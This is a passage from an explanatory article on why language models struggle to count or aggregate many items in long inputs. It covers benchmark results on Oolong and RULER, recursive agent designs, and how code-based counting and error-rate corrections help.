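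Even a low error rate per item could cause a collapse like this. A model that gets each item right 99.9% of the time would get all 2,000 right only 14% of the time. But some models made far more mistakes than that. When Chen and colleagues asked for an answer to every item as well as the total, the average number of wrong items in failed attempts ranged from about 5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 117 for Grok 4 Fast. Output was also limited to 20,000 tokens, or ten per item for the largest lists, which left little room to reason about each one.

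### Frontier models on long inputs

On Oolong, the benchmark for combining information from long inputs, models can run out of room because they need to write something about every item. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out while reasoning and returned no answer to 64% of the synthetic questions at 256,000 tokens, and Bertsch and colleagues found the same problem in 45% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 often declined to answer, attempting only 32% of the questions at that length and getting about half of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. A high reasoning setting improved GPT-5 nano's scores on short inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

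Recognizing the items was not the models' main difficulty. When Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label next to each item, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points.

More recent results show the same gap between retrieving and combining. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave GPT-5.4 complete documents of different lengths and let it reason before answering:

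| Test | 10,000 tokens | 40,000 tokens | 160,000 tokens | 320,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, mostly retrieval | 95% | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| Oolong, synthetic questions | 72% | 60% | 56% | 48% |
| Oolong, random guessing | 23% | 18% | 19% | 16% |

Each Oolong score is based on 30 questions, so it could easily be off by several points. Numerical answers also get partial credit: 75% for a count that is off by one and 24% for one that is off by five. A score of 48% therefore doesn't mean that 48% of the answers were exact.

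Sandlund also trained a much smaller model to divide the work. It can read a limited stretch of the document and start copies of itself, each with a context of 8,000 tokens. For a counting question, every copy passes half of its range to another copy until the pieces are small enough to read, and the copies then add up their tallies as they return them. This is the method of partial counts, except that the model decides where to split. It scored 61% on Oolong at 10,000 tokens and 47% at 320,000, about the same as GPT-5.4 on the longest documents.

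Dividing the text can also lose information. In RULER's task of finding the most common words, the smaller model's score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000, because its copies did not pass on complete tallies. Complete tallies are needed because a word can be the most common in the whole document without standing out in any one piece.

In late 2026, strong models can count short lists, and even small models often can if they write the items down. Models still struggle with long inputs that contain hundreds or thousands of relevant items when they have to work through them in a single context without code. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, so its scores probably understate what the newest ones can do.

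### What code can count

A program tracks its position and adds correctly at any input length. Running code can count the letter a or the word "apple" in a file exactly, provided that the program reads the file directly and the model doesn't have to copy the contents into the code.

Code also helps when a model has to interpret the items. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), GPT-5 scored 59% on 199 synthetic Oolong questions when it read the whole document and 72% as a coding agent, which can write and run programs. A system in which these agents delegate parts of the work to further agents reached 81% with GPT-5 and 90% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These large gains fit the finding that labels alone help little, because code handles the part of the task that the models do worst.

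*LCM* (2026) gives the model less control. Its software loops over the items, sends each one to a language model with the same instructions, and collects the answers in a fixed format. This ensures that the system processes each item exactly once. A program can then count the labels exactly.

The labels may still be wrong, and exact addition does not correct them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions ask about a place, and the model labels 99% of each kind correctly. It misses one of the 100 and wrongly includes nine of the other 900, so the program counts 108. These mistakes mostly push the total in one direction, unlike the random errors of a model that loses its place. If someone has measured the error rates on a labelled sample, a simple correction gives the right total on average. Here, subtracting the 10 false matches expected if none of the 1,000 questions were about a place, then dividing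 by 0.98, gives 100.

Counting is harder when the text has no clear items to loop over. Part of Oolong uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many spells of a certain kind the characters cast. Players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it much later or revise what happened. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search and the ability to run code, with up to five steps per question. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the transcripts directly. The search may have missed events that players described in unexpected words. Two mentions may also refer to the same spell, and that has to be settled before a program can add up the events that the search found.
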